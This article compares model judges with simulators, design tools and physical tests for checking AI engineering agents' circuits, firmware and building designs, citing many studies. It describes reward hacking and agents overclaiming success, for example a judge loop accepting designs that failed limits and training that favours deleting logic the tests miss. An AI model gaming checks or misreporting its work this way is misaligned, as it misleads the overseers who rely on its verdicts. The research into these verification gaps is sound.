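# Checking AI engineering agents by running their work: design tools, simulators and physical tests compared with model judges

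## What does it mean to oversee an agent by running its work?

An engineering agent is a large language model that uses tools over many steps to produce a technical artefact, such as a circuit, a program for a device, a building structure or a laboratory protocol. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that builds the model's context, calls the tools and keeps track of state. Somebody then has to decide whether the artefact is fit to use. A second language model, called a model judge, can assess the artefact or the record of how the agent made it. Alternatively, a machine can perform an execution check, which runs the artefact in a design tool, a simulator or the physical world and bases the verdict on what happens.

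A human expert could in principle read everything instead, but many projects now produce too much for that. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word requirements document. Twelve hours later it had produced several variants of a complete processor, down to the layout file that a chip factory works from. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent whose finished chip layout contains 224,181 standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks of chip design. Even with close supervision, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, logged only 11 human messages against 115 simulations for three changes to a processor. Ordinary software has the same problem, and Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, adds that machine-written code looks right whether or not it is, which makes its bugs harder to spot.

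Engineering design tasks also usually have no single correct answer to check against. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues point out that infinitely many controllers can hold a stirred tank at the right temperature. Their benchmark therefore pairs each of its 101 design tasks, drawn from nine engineering fields, with a script that tests whether the submitted design meets the requirements.

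### One inverted pin

Suppose an agent must write the firmware (the program on a small device's own processor) for a heat alarm that lights a lamp when a sensor reads above 30 °C. The lamp is wired between the power supply and a processor pin, so it lights when the pin goes low. The agent's code drives the pin high to switch the lamp on, which turns it off instead.

Suppose a line in the program sets the lamp pin high above 30 °C. The line would be correct on many boards, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the wiring table, which shows that this lamp lights when the pin is low. The compiler accepts the line because high and low are both legal values. Running the program in a simulator and reading only the text it prints also misses the fault. The simulated room stays at 22 °C and the program prints "lamp off", although the simulated lamp is lit. The fault appears when somebody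 raises the temperature to 31 °C and inspects the lamp, which goes dark while the program prints "lamp on". Anyone who warmed the sensor on a real board and looked at the lamp would see the same fault.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such faults are, using eight models and 598 firmware tasks. When the agents had only a compiler, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed hidden tests on simulated hardware. Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed output raised the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, to 80.8%. Letting them also change the inputs and inspect the components raised it to 89.1%. Of 309 failures that this fuller access repaired, a third involved reversed pin or threshold logic that had gone undetected while the inputs did not change.

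### From intent to verdict

Intent is what the person who set the task wanted, perhaps a warning before the goods in a storeroom spoil. The specification is the written version, which might say that a lamp must be on above 30 °C. A test is one trial of the specification, such as setting the temperature to 31 °C for two seconds and then checking whether the lamp is on. The verdict is the resulting pass or fail, and part of the intent can be lost at every step.

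Lahiri illustrates the first gap with a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. No tool can settle which is right, because only the user can say what was intended. But users can answer small questions. In a small study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri reports, approving or rejecting a few generated tests raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

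The problem between specification and test is coverage, meaning how much of the behaviour that matters a check exercises. A test at 31 °C does not show what happens at 30.1 °C or with the sensor unplugged. Tests can also be too strict. While Zhao and colleagues built part of their benchmark, 52 of the first 58 repairs were to the tests themselves. Some tests had passed stale or hard-coded outputs, and others had failed good firmware over a timing window. A formal proof covers every input, but it shows only that the code meets the formal specification, which can itself be too weak. Lahiri describes a specification for "the common elements of two lists" that expert reviewers had rated strong, even though an empty list always satisfies it.

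The last gap lies in the machinery. If the simulated lamp has the wrong polarity, a sound test gives a faulty program a pass.

### Three uses of a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for a verdict: supplying a reward while a model is in training, guiding an agent during its work, and evaluating the work afterwards. The same mistake in a verdict has different consequences in each use.

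A wrong pass at acceptance lets a bad artefact out into the world, and a misleading verdict used as feedback also wastes effort. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, built an agent that designs building structures and revises them until a physics engine shows that they meet every limit in the building code. When they replaced the engine with a model judge that received the design parameters but no simulation results, 44.41% of the evaluations went into misdirected repairs. Agents can also overlook good feedback. Zhao and colleagues found that in 43.1% of the runs that still failed with full simulator access, the agent had missed a bug visible in its own simulator output. Wang and colleagues report something similar from 95 failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent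 acted on it. A language model annotated these runs, so the figures are a rough guide.

When a verdict is used as a reward, it changes the model itself. Any error in the verdict recurs over many attempts, and training can favour whatever earns a pass, including reward hacking, in which the model gets a passing verdict in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Its experiments use language models to grade written responses. Cheaper graders supply the rewards, while stronger ones, too expensive for training, score the finished models. Even if training tolerates errors in a verdict, that does not justify accepting finished work on the same verdict.

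For the same reason, careful evaluations include a held-out check, a test the agent never sees and so cannot optimise against. Jiang and colleagues held back earthquake and wind simulations and also applied a rule on beam proportions. When the agent used one particular language model, 91.28% of designs met the limits checked inside the loop and 35.64% passed every check. Much of the drop came from the beam rule, which the loop had not enforced.

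### What each kind of check rests on

Design tools apply fixed rules to the artefact. They include compilers and, in chip design, synthesis tools, which translate RTL (register-transfer level code, the usual way to describe a digital circuit) into logic gates. Equivalence checkers prove that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input sequence. These verdicts are exact, but they depend on the rules and on what the tool compares the artefact with. The layout in *ChipOmni* had no design-rule violations and no mismatch with its schematic, which is good evidence that it implements the circuit but not that the circuit is the one somebody wanted. Design tools also catch faults that simulation misses. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) describes circuits that simulate correctly but contain constructs with no hardware equivalent, or need more resources than the target chip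 has.

A simulator computes behaviour from a model of the world, so its results depend on that model and on the chosen inputs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out checks use the same physical model as the loop. Both could therefore miss an error in that model.

Physical tests use a real device instead of a model. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent's code runs on the actual device while equipment applies inputs and measures outputs. *FPGAgent* (2026) warns that designs which pass simulation may fail on a physical FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuitry), because simulation and hardware differ in how they move data and manage resources. But the result of a physical test still depends on the particular device, the inputs and the length of the run. Itoh and Kadomoto report a processor change that saved cycles in a 10-iteration simulation but used 9.98% more cycles over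 8,000 iterations on the board. A full-length simulation gave the same count as the board but finished more than three hours later. The board's speed made it practical to run past iteration 238, where the slowdown began.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by soundness and by how hard they are to game. Formal proof comes first, then executable tests, then simulators and physical instruments, with human experts well below and a model's own judgement last. Only formal proof guarantees that what it accepts is true, and that guarantee covers only the formal statement. The ranking is useful, but it leaves out coverage. An executable test of a heat alarm still ranks second even if it never warms the sensor.

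Some systems combine reading and running. Sun and colleagues built one in which language models choose the checks and review the evidence, and the checks can run on the delivered files. On 36 tasks with both good and bad candidate runs, the system ranked a good run first (counting ties) on 30. The same model did so on 24 when it scored only the record of each run.

### Ground truth as a matter of degree

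Ground truth is the result that researchers treat as correct when they score other verdicts. It always comes from some check, which can be incomplete or wrong.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested model judges on 120 pairs of correct and buggy circuits, labelled by simulation. On inspection, six of the "buggy" circuits turned out to be functionally equivalent to their correct partners. They had failed only because of how the simulator handled things like explicit delays and events at time zero. Half of the bugs the judges had apparently missed came from these six pairs, where the judges had been right to find no bug.

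A test on a real device is not conclusive either. Zhao and colleagues ran 60 firmware programs on physical boards, and the outcome matched the simulator for 59. The exception was a compass program that read only two of the sensor's three axes. It failed in simulation because, according to the datasheet, the sensor freezes its output until the processor has read all three. The sensor on the physical board was a clone without that lock, so the program appeared to work there, and the correct verdict depends on which sensor the product will use.

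### Two error rates that share a name

Once there is a ground truth, every verdict falls into one of four cells. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, had language models judge circuits that other models had written, of which between 55.9% and 59.7% were correct, depending on the writer. One judge, the now dated Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 64.0% of the correct circuits and 29.4% of the wrong ones. Applied to 100 designs of which 58 are correct, those rates give roughly this:

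| | Correct design | Wrong design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 37 | 12 | 49 |
| Judge rejects | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Recall is the share of correct work that the check accepts, 37 of 58. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts, 12 of 42, or 29%. The false share of acceptances is the share of accepted work that is wrong, the same 12 designs out of 49, or about a quarter.

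The second rate depends on how much of the incoming work is correct. Write *p* for that proportion, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-accept rate:

false share of acceptances = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

If only 10 of the 100 designs are correct, the same judge accepts about 6 correct designs and 26 wrong ones, so about 80% of the designs it accepts are wrong. If 90 are correct, that figure drops to about 5%. In practice *f*, the share of wrong designs the judge accepts, also varies with the model that produced them. The same judge accepted 10.5% of the wrong circuits from one model and 47.9% of those from another.

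A judge can also have a low false-accept rate simply because it accepts very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another judge in the same experiment, accepted only 3.3% of the wrong circuits, about a ninth of Gemini's rate. But it accepted only 13.9% of the correct ones, so 15% of the circuits it accepted were still wrong.

Papers use "false positive" when reporting both the false-accept rate and the share of acceptances that are wrong. Alvanaki and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the false-accept rate. Jiang and colleagues report the share of wrong acceptances when they say that 58.43% of the designs their model judge accepted were false positives. Mahmud treats a bug as the positive case, so a false positive there would be a correct circuit that the judge rejects.

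Zhao and colleagues mix the two meanings. They write that older checks accept 25–39% of broken firmware, but their calculation gives the share of accepted firmware that is broken. The difference matters because a check that passes any program that compiles will accept every broken program that compiles, so its false-accept rate on those programs is 100%.

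## How do chip-design tools turn an agent's code into a pass, a fail or a reward?

Chip designers can't patch a finished chip like a program, so they run their code through a series of automatic tools before a factory makes the chip. The early tools can stop a design by reporting an error, and the last ones estimate its speed, size and power use. Researchers now use the same tools to train language models. They turn the tools' output into a reward, a number that measures how good an answer was, and adjust the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

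### A full adder from source code to gates

A full adder is small enough to follow the whole way. It adds three one-bit numbers (`a`, `b` and a carry `cin` from the previous column) and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. In Verilog, with `^` for exclusive-or, `&` for and, and `|` for or, it looks like this:

```verilog
module full_adder(input a, input b, input cin,
                  output sum, output cout);
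  assign sum  = a ^ b ^ cin;
  assign cout = (a & b) | (a & cin) | (b & cin);
endmodule
```

The carry must be 1 whenever at least two inputs are 1. If an agent forgets the last term, `(b & cin)`, the carry is wrong for exactly one of the eight input combinations: `a` = 0, `b` = 1, `cin` = 1.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | Verilog code | A runnable simulation, or error messages |
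| Lint | Verilog code | Warnings about suspicious code |
| Simulate | The compiled circuit and a testbench | Pass or fail |
| Prove equivalence | The circuit and a reference circuit | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer in time |
| Synthesise | Verilog code and a library of gates | A network of gates |
| Measure | The network and data about each gate | Estimated power, delay and area |

The compiler rejects misspelt keywords, undeclared signals and connections to ports that do not exist. It accepts the faulty adder because the code is legal Verilog. Compilers differ in what they treat as legal. *SiliconGym* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers with two simulators, the open-source Icarus Verilog and the commercial Xcelium. On one task, Xcelium accepted all 20 of a model's answers, while Icarus rejected all 20 because its support for the `break` statement is limited.

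A linter flags code that is legal but probably a mistake, such as a signal too narrow for the value it receives, or an unused input. *RTL-Interact* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the open-source linter Verilator and includes training tasks in which the model must clear its warnings without changing what the circuit does. The faulty adder would probably produce no warning, since all three inputs still appear in the code.

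Simulation is the first stage that can catch the missing term. A testbench is a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. To catch this error, it has to include the input 0, 1, 1. Testing all eight inputs is easy, but an 8-bit multiplier has 65,536. In *Alpha-RTL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked on a floating-point unit of the XuanTie C910 processor that has 49 input bits, or about 563 trillion combinations. Their testbench tries about 1,050. The selection is sensible and includes all zeros, all ones, single bits in every position, 800 random cases and 100 cases of near-equal numbers. Still, the paper calls designs functionally equivalent to the original because they pass on this sample.

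An equivalence checker tries to prove that the agent's circuit matches a reference circuit on every possible input, rather than testing a sample. It would find the input 0, 1, 1 and report it as a counterexample even if nobody had thought to test it. But it needs a correct reference circuit. One exists when an agent is improving an old design or practising on solved problems, but usually not when it is designing something new. If the reference contains an error, the checker will reject any circuit that fixes it. Circuits with memory are harder to check because their output also depends on earlier inputs. A complete proof can take too long, so the tool may cover only a fixed number of clock cycles. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 20 steps for such circuits, and one faulty audio circuit first gave a wrong output at step 19.

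Some papers use "equivalence checking" for something weaker. Shi and colleagues, for example, state that their check simulates the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

Synthesis rejects code with no hardware counterpart, such as a loop whose length depends on the input. It does not detect the missing carry term and would build the faulty adder exactly as written. The measuring tools then estimate power, area and the delay along the slowest path, together known as PPA (power, performance and area). Multiplying the three and dividing by the same product for the reference gives a ratio, and a value below 1 is an improvement.

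Zhang and colleagues measured two correct ways of writing the adder's carry. The reference used two half adders, and a trained model had written the three-term version above. The open-source synthesis tool Yosys turned each into five gates. The model's version had 4.8% more area than the reference, but it was 12.5% faster and used less power, for a relative cost of 0.87. The commercial tool Genus mapped both versions to a single ready-made full-adder cell, so the relative cost was 1.00 and a company using Genus would gain nothing from the model's version.

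The same design gets different figures in different set-ups. Zhou and colleagues compared their own measurements of a benchmark's reference designs with the published ones. The median difference was 0.6% for area, 8.2% for delay and 31.3% for power. This is a good reason to base the reward on the ratio between the candidate's and the reference's figures, both measured in the same set-up, instead of on an absolute figure.

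### From verdicts to a reward

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, check syntax, then function, then synthesis, and finally power, delay and area. They compute a later reward only if the candidate has earned the one before it, and everything after a failure counts as zero. Syntax, function and synthesis each give 0 or 1, and a candidate earns the function reward only by passing every test case. The last three rewards are ratios:

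reward for area = reference area / candidate's area

and likewise for power and delay. A circuit with 20% less area than the reference therefore earns 1/0.8 = 1.25. This gating means that a model cannot earn an area reward with a tiny circuit that fails its tests. It also saves work: when Zhang and colleagues replayed a batch of 256 answers from this kind of training, only 106 reached synthesis.

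Zhou and colleagues add everything up into one number:

reward = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (reference cost / candidate's cost)

Here "cost" is the product of area, delay and power. For three versions of the adder, the formula gives:

| Version | Syntax | Function | Reference cost / cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing carry term, caught in simulation | 1 | 0 | not computed | 0.1 |
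| Correct, same cost as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 11.1 |
| Correct, 20% less area, same delay and power | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 13.6 |

Code that does not compile can still earn part of the 0.1, but it earns less the more errors the compiler reports. The best design for the XuanTie unit cut area times delay from 3.40 million to 1.38 million, a ratio of 2.46 and a reward of 25.72. Power was not counted in that case. The trained model's adder from the previous example would earn 12.6 with Yosys and 11.1 with Genus.

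Under this formula, a design that fails simulation can receive a reward of at most 0.1, but the paper lists best rewards of 0.89 and 1.00 for two runs that never produced a working design. The software may not have matched the published formula.

Chen and colleagues avoid adding raw rewards, because a ratio with no upper limit could swamp a reward that is only ever 0 or 1. They generate eight answers to each prompt and compare them with one another, separately for each kind of reward:

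advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the three adders above formed one group, their function rewards of 0, 1 and 1 would become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. Their area rewards of 0, 1 and 1.25 would become −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. The smaller working adder would get the same credit for function as the larger one and about twice as much for area. Chen and colleagues add the parts only after this conversion, with a fixed weight for function and weights for power, delay and area that depend on what the prompt asked for. The weights for formatting, syntax and synthesis shrink as the model gets better at them.

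*EARL* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for circuits that are not fully correct. An all-or-nothing function reward would give the same score to a circuit that is wrong in one case and a circuit that is wrong in every case. In *EARL*, code that does not compile earns nothing. A partly correct interface (the module's name and ports) earns something, and a fully correct one earns more. Yosys's equivalence checker then compares the circuit with a reference. A proven match earns the maximum and a near miss slightly less, although the paper gives no values and does not explain how it measures a near miss. Partial credit helps a weak model, which might otherwise receive only zeros.

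Rewarding efficiency makes missed faults more harmful. Suppose the testbench never tries the input 0, 1, 1, and leaving out the carry term cuts the adder's area by a third without changing delay or power. The faulty adder then gets a reward of 0.1 + 1 + 15 = 16.1, more than any version in the table. Deleting logic is an easy way to make a circuit smaller, and training will favour it wherever the tests don't catch the resulting fault.

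Zhang and colleagues looked for this among 508 candidate designs that had passed simulation. Of these, 54 appeared to save more than 5% of the reference's area, but 31 of them failed further checks. A formal tool found inputs on which 24 behaved differently from the reference, two had the wrong ports, and five relied on starting values that the rules for the target chip did not allow. Of the remaining 23, eight had a complete proof, 14 had passed only the 20-step check, and one had run out of time. One of the failures was the audio circuit, whose narrower counters saved 34.9% of the area but changed how it counted and reset. The 57% failure rate applies only to designs with large apparent savings, which an efficiency reward favours, and not to everything that passes simulation.

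Rewards can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Zhang and colleagues ran four identical copies of one 23-line design at the same time, and the copies scored 1, 0, 1 and 1 because the machine ran out of memory. A fixed memory budget for each run makes the score repeatable, but a design that needs more than its budget will then always fail.

### Rewards learned from earlier simulations

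In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated many designs in advance and trained a second language model, called a reward model, to predict which ones do better, instead of running a testbench on every answer during training. For each problem, a language model wrote ten designs. Each design's score was its pass rate, from 0 to 1, on five to ten machine-written testbenches. Designs that scored below 0.2 went through up to two rounds of repair, and the original design then received the average score of its repaired versions.

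From these scores Teng and colleagues built about 240,000 pairs of a better and a worse design. The better one had to score above 0.8 and beat the other by more than 0.4. Training then minimises

−log σ(*R*(better) − *R*(worse))

where *R* is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the better design scores well above the worse one.

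The resulting reward model is a model judge trained on execution results, but it does not run the code it scores. A testbench that includes the input 0, 1, 1 fails the faulty adder every time, whereas the reward model has to detect the missing term from the code alone and may give a high score to code that closely resembles a correct adder. The repair rule makes this more likely, because it gives a broken design credit for being easy to fix.

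In return, Teng and colleagues get a graded signal where raw simulation results would be mostly zeros. With the repair step, their model solved 65.3% of the problems in the VerilogEval benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 53.2% without it. Also changing how training weighted the examples raised this to 69.3%. The same base model reached 42.1% when trained only to imitate worked examples.

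It is unclear whether learned or direct rewards train better models. Two projects started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder. On the human-written VerilogEval problems, Chen and colleagues reached 62.2% with direct rewards, and Teng and colleagues reached 69.3% with a learned reward. On RTLLM, a set of 29 larger design tasks, direct rewards did better, reaching 87.2% within five attempts compared with 66.0% for the learned reward. The projects also used different training data and sampling settings, so the reward may not explain either gap.

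### What training on tool feedback gained

Chen and colleagues report results before training, after imitation of worked examples, and after further training with tool rewards. For Qwen2.5-Coder they were:

| Measure | Base model | After imitation | After tool rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval (human-written), solved on first attempt | 27.8% | 34.7% | 62.2% |
| RTLLM version 2, solved within five attempts | 53.1% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
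| RTLLM version 2, relative cost of correct designs | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.88 |

Training by imitation made this model's circuits correct more often but less efficient. The same happened with one of the other three base models, while the remaining two improved on both measures. Training with rewards from the design tools improved both measures for all four models. The efficiency figures are less reliable than the rest, because each average covers only the tasks that the model solved, and a better model solves a different set of tasks.

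Removing one reward at a time shows what each contributes. Without the function reward, first-attempt success on RTLLM fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Without the rewards for power, delay and area, it fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but relative cost rose from 0.81 to 1.91. So training a model to write correct circuits does not also teach it to write efficient ones.

One of the improved designs was a barrel shifter, which moves the bits of a number by a chosen distance. The specification described it as a series of multiplexers (switches that select one of two inputs) built from a named submodule. The trained model described only the shifting behaviour and left the structure to the synthesis tool. This reduced the area by 13.3%. Chen and colleagues present the design as satisfying the human's intent. It may, but the testbench compares only outputs, so the design would have passed even if the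 human had needed that submodule.

The gains carry over less well to other kinds of task. Shi and colleagues tested the released ChipSeek model on CVDP, a set of 302 problems that include modifying, optimising and debugging existing code. It solved 20.4% on the first attempt. Their approach trains a model to call the tools while it works. A correct final design gets a reward of 1.5 if the model's first check succeeded, 1.2 if the model needed revisions and its last check succeeded, and 0.8 if it never completed a successful check. A wrong final design gets nothing, even if the model's checks succeeded.

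Training with this reward raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on CVDP from 39.5% to 44.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 42.5% to 48.7%. The smaller model also went from 4.7 tool calls per problem to 1.7. Before this training, it had sometimes repeated simulations that it had already passed. When Shi and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the final design, the smaller model scored 39.7%, so nearly all of its gain depended on rewarding how it checked its work.

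A separate test suggests that the reward training improved the model's use of feedback but not its first drafts. On 100 tasks without tool access, it wrote a correct design from scratch 26 times, compared with 27 before the training. Given a broken design and the tool's error report, it produced a correct repair 35 times, up from 26. Merely giving a model access to tools has mixed results. On CVDP, access raised the score of GPT-5.2, now an old model, from 41.5% to 51.5%, but lowered that of CodeV-R1, a model specialised in Verilog, from 31.7% to 23.2%.

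Zhou and colleagues keep training the model while it works on a single design. On the XuanTie unit, an 8-billion-parameter model without this training made 3,200 attempts and produced no working circuit. With the same number of attempts, training during the search cut the product of area and delay by 13.3%. Feeding earlier designs back into the prompt raised the reduction to 45.3%, and also adjusting the training settings during the run raised it to 59.4%. These results come from single runs. Four other runs of the full method had an average best reward of 21.96, or a reduction of roughly 52%. Tool feedback alone was not enough, since a standard form of reinforcement learning without the earlier designs in the prompt also produced no working circuit.

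Zhou and colleagues' results on the RTLLM designs need more caution. The average cost reduction was 65.1% on 44 designs, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier system, which used a different language model. But an 8-bit adder came out at 1.4% of the reference's cost, and a small state machine at 1.1%. Such large savings in such simple circuits suggest a problem with the measurement or the test. They acknowledge that their timing tool reports zero delay for a few designs.

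### Do the gains survive commercial tools?

Most of this research uses free tools, while chip companies generally rely on commercial ones. The difference seems small for correctness. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with Icarus, a free simulator, and another with Xcelium, a commercial one. When both were scored with Xcelium, the first solved 44.08% of the VerilogEval problems and the second solved 44.24%. The result shows that the skill carries over between simulators, but not how much the training added, because there is no score for the untrained model on this test.

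Efficiency gains carry over less reliably from one synthesis tool to another. Zhang and colleagues collected 178 answers that beat their reference designs under the open-source tool Yosys and synthesised them again with Genus. Under Genus, 34 were still better, 98 were within 0.1% of the reference and 46 were worse. One multiplier's cost relative to its reference was 0.26 under Yosys and 1.02 under Genus.

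Chen and colleagues found much better transfer with another commercial tool, Design Compiler. Their model's average relative cost was 0.76 under Yosys and 0.81 under Design Compiler. Part of the difference between the two groups' findings may come from how they count. An average can stay low when most small savings disappear, as long as a few large ones survive. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, for example, one divider had a relative cost of 0.93 in the open-source flow and 0.30 under Genus. The models, designs and synthesis tools also differed. Even in the results of Chen and colleagues, much of their model's advantage over other models disappeared under Design Compiler. The relative cost of one competitor, OriGen, fell from 1.45 under Yosys to 0.97.

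Training with the commercial tools from the start helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues trained with the ChipSeek reward for 200 updates and compared 24 designs using Genus. The relative cost was 1.016 before training, 1.012 after training with open-source tools and 1.001 after training with commercial ones. Four of the 24 designs accounted for all the change. Each set of tools had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about which tools to train with. It does suggest that a model has less to gain from rewriting the code for small circuits when the synthesis tool is good.

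### Agents from the tool vendors

*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late September that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design tools, now sell agents too, largely built on Nvidia's technology and with varying claims of autonomy. Downing writes that these agents "all answer to older tools". Cadence makes Xcelium and Genus, and Synopsys makes Design Compiler, so a customer can buy an agent and the tools that check its work from the same company.

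## How much wrong work do model judges accept that execution would reject?

Measured false-accept rates for model judges range from 1% to 66%, depending on the judge, who wrote the work and what the judge can see.

### A judge in place of a physics engine

In the most controlled comparison, Jiang and colleagues replaced the physics engine in their building-design agent with a model judge and changed nothing else.

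The agent starts from a description of a building and its site, which determines the building code that applies and the wind and earthquake loads. It then chooses the number of concrete cores and walls, the shape of the core, the size of the beams, the grade of concrete and the width of the columns. The physics engine calculates how the structure responds, such as how far each storey shifts sideways, and turns every result into a margin:

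margin = *s* × (limit − calculated value) / |limit|

Here *s* is +1 when the limit is a maximum and −1 when it is a minimum, so a positive margin always means the value is within the limit. If a storey may shift by at most 0.0020 of its height and the engine calculates 0.0017, the margin is +0.15. If each storey must also have at least 70% of the stiffness of the one above and one storey has 63%, that margin is −0.10. The verdict depends on the smallest margin, so this design fails.

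An ordinary search program, not the language model, sets the column width. It tries the widest column first. If that passes, it keeps halving the range of widths to find the narrowest column that still passes. If the widest column fails, the language model receives the limits the design broke and picks one change, such as adding a wall. The agent can make at most three such changes and 15 calls to the engine.

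For the swap, Jiang and colleagues chose 60 buildings in advance and ran each three times, which gave 180 answers per arrangement. The judge read the description, the code limits and the design's parameters, but none of the engine's results. Afterwards the engine checked every design the agent submitted.

| Source of the verdict | Designs accepted | Of these, within the limits | False share of acceptances | Time per run |
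|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 140 | 140 | 0% | 111 s |
| Judge, same model as the agent | 89 | 37 | 58.43% | 238 s |
| Judge, stronger model | 72 | 31 | 56.94% | 343 s |

When the agent's own model was the judge, the agent claimed success on 49.44% of the answers but succeeded on 20.56%. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted fewer designs but was wrong about the ones it accepted almost as often.

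The engine's 0% was guaranteed, because the engine was checked against its own verdicts. The judge's figures don't show how often it would err on randomly chosen designs, for two reasons. The search looks for the thinnest column the judge will accept, so even slight leniency can produce a column that is too thin. The 60 buildings were also hard cases that couldn't be solved by changing column width alone.

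### Poor judgement or missing evidence?

The judge had only a list of column and beam sizes, and working out how far a tower sways from that list takes a structural calculation. Separating bad judgement from missing evidence would require testing a judge that receives the engine's results. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a judge, but another of their experiments comes close.

Four general-purpose coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, had the same physics engine as a tool, again with 15 calls, and decided for themselves when a design was ready. They used the same language model as in the swap experiment, and 74% to 84% of their answers met the code limits, compared with 91% when the engine controlled acceptance. That gap is 7 to 17 percentage points, compared with 57 in the swap experiment, where the judge had no results to look at. The two experiments used different sets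 of buildings, so the comparison is rough.

The result also varied by model. With GLM 5.2 Fast, three of the four coding agents did better than the loop in which the engine decided. With Kimi K3, the best coding agent reached 54% against the loop's 83%, and many of the agents' runs timed out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on what decides whether the work passes. Their numbers fit at least as well with the narrower conclusion that a language model decides badly without access to the physics, but often tolerably with it.

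Evidence from software supports this. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six model reviewers received official test results in place of unchecked evidence. Five rejected fewer acceptable patches (proposed code changes), and two judged every patch correctly. Official test results nearly reveal the correct verdict, so this is an upper bound on how much evidence can help. In another of the paper's experiments, merely telling two judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

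### Strict and lenient judges of circuits

Judging by reading should work better for circuits than for towers, because a circuit's code contains everything needed to work out its behaviour. Alvanaki and colleagues tested this kind of judging on 78 hardware design tasks. Four language models each wrote five circuits per task, and the same four then judged the circuits from the specification and the code. The benchmark's official tests determined which circuits were correct. The researchers excluded eight tasks, mostly because a design tool could not process the circuits.

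| Judge | Correct circuits accepted | Wrong circuits accepted | Difference | False share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0% | 29.4% | 34.6 points | 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.5% | 20.2% | 40.3 points | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.9% | 3.3% | 10.6 points | 14.9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.1% | 1.1% | 5.0 points | 11.7% |

The difference between the two acceptance rates, known as the Youden index, measures how well a judge tells good work from bad. A perfect judge scores 100 points, and a judge that ignores the code scores 0. The two lenient judges scored much higher than the two strict ones.

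About 42% of the circuits were wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would have had 42% wrong circuits among those it accepted. Qwen 3 Coder reduced that share to 12%, but it rejected 94% of the correct circuits. GPT-OSS-120B accepted most of the correct circuits, but a fifth of those it accepted were wrong. None of the four judges is reliable enough to be the only check before an expensive step.

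Gemini's false-accept rate was not the only one that changed with the model that had written the circuit:

| Judge | Written by Claude | Written by Gemini | Written by GPT-OSS | Written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1% | 43.4% | 47.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.5% | 26.5% | 37.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

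All four judges accepted more wrong circuits from Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B than from Claude and Qwen. These four models wrote correct circuits about equally often, so their success rates don't explain the difference. Favouritism towards a judge's own circuits doesn't explain it well either. GPT-OSS was most lenient with its own circuits, but Gemini was more lenient with GPT-OSS's circuits than with its own.

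Gemini also accepted 78.3% of GPT-OSS's correct circuits but only 49.5% of Qwen's. It accepted GPT-OSS's work more often whether or not the work was correct, which suggests that its verdicts depended partly on how the code looked. A comparison of GPT-OSS and Qwen based on these verdicts would have shown a large gap in quality, but the official tests showed almost none.

### Newer judges and stronger agents

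All four of those judges are 2025-era models. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested later models on software patches written by 35 publicly released configurations of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent. Each configuration had tried to fix the same 250 reported problems in real software projects. The judges saw the project's name, the problem report and the patch, but could not run anything. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

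| Judge | Correct patches accepted (median agent) | Wrong patches accepted (median agent) | Wrong patches accepted (range across agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
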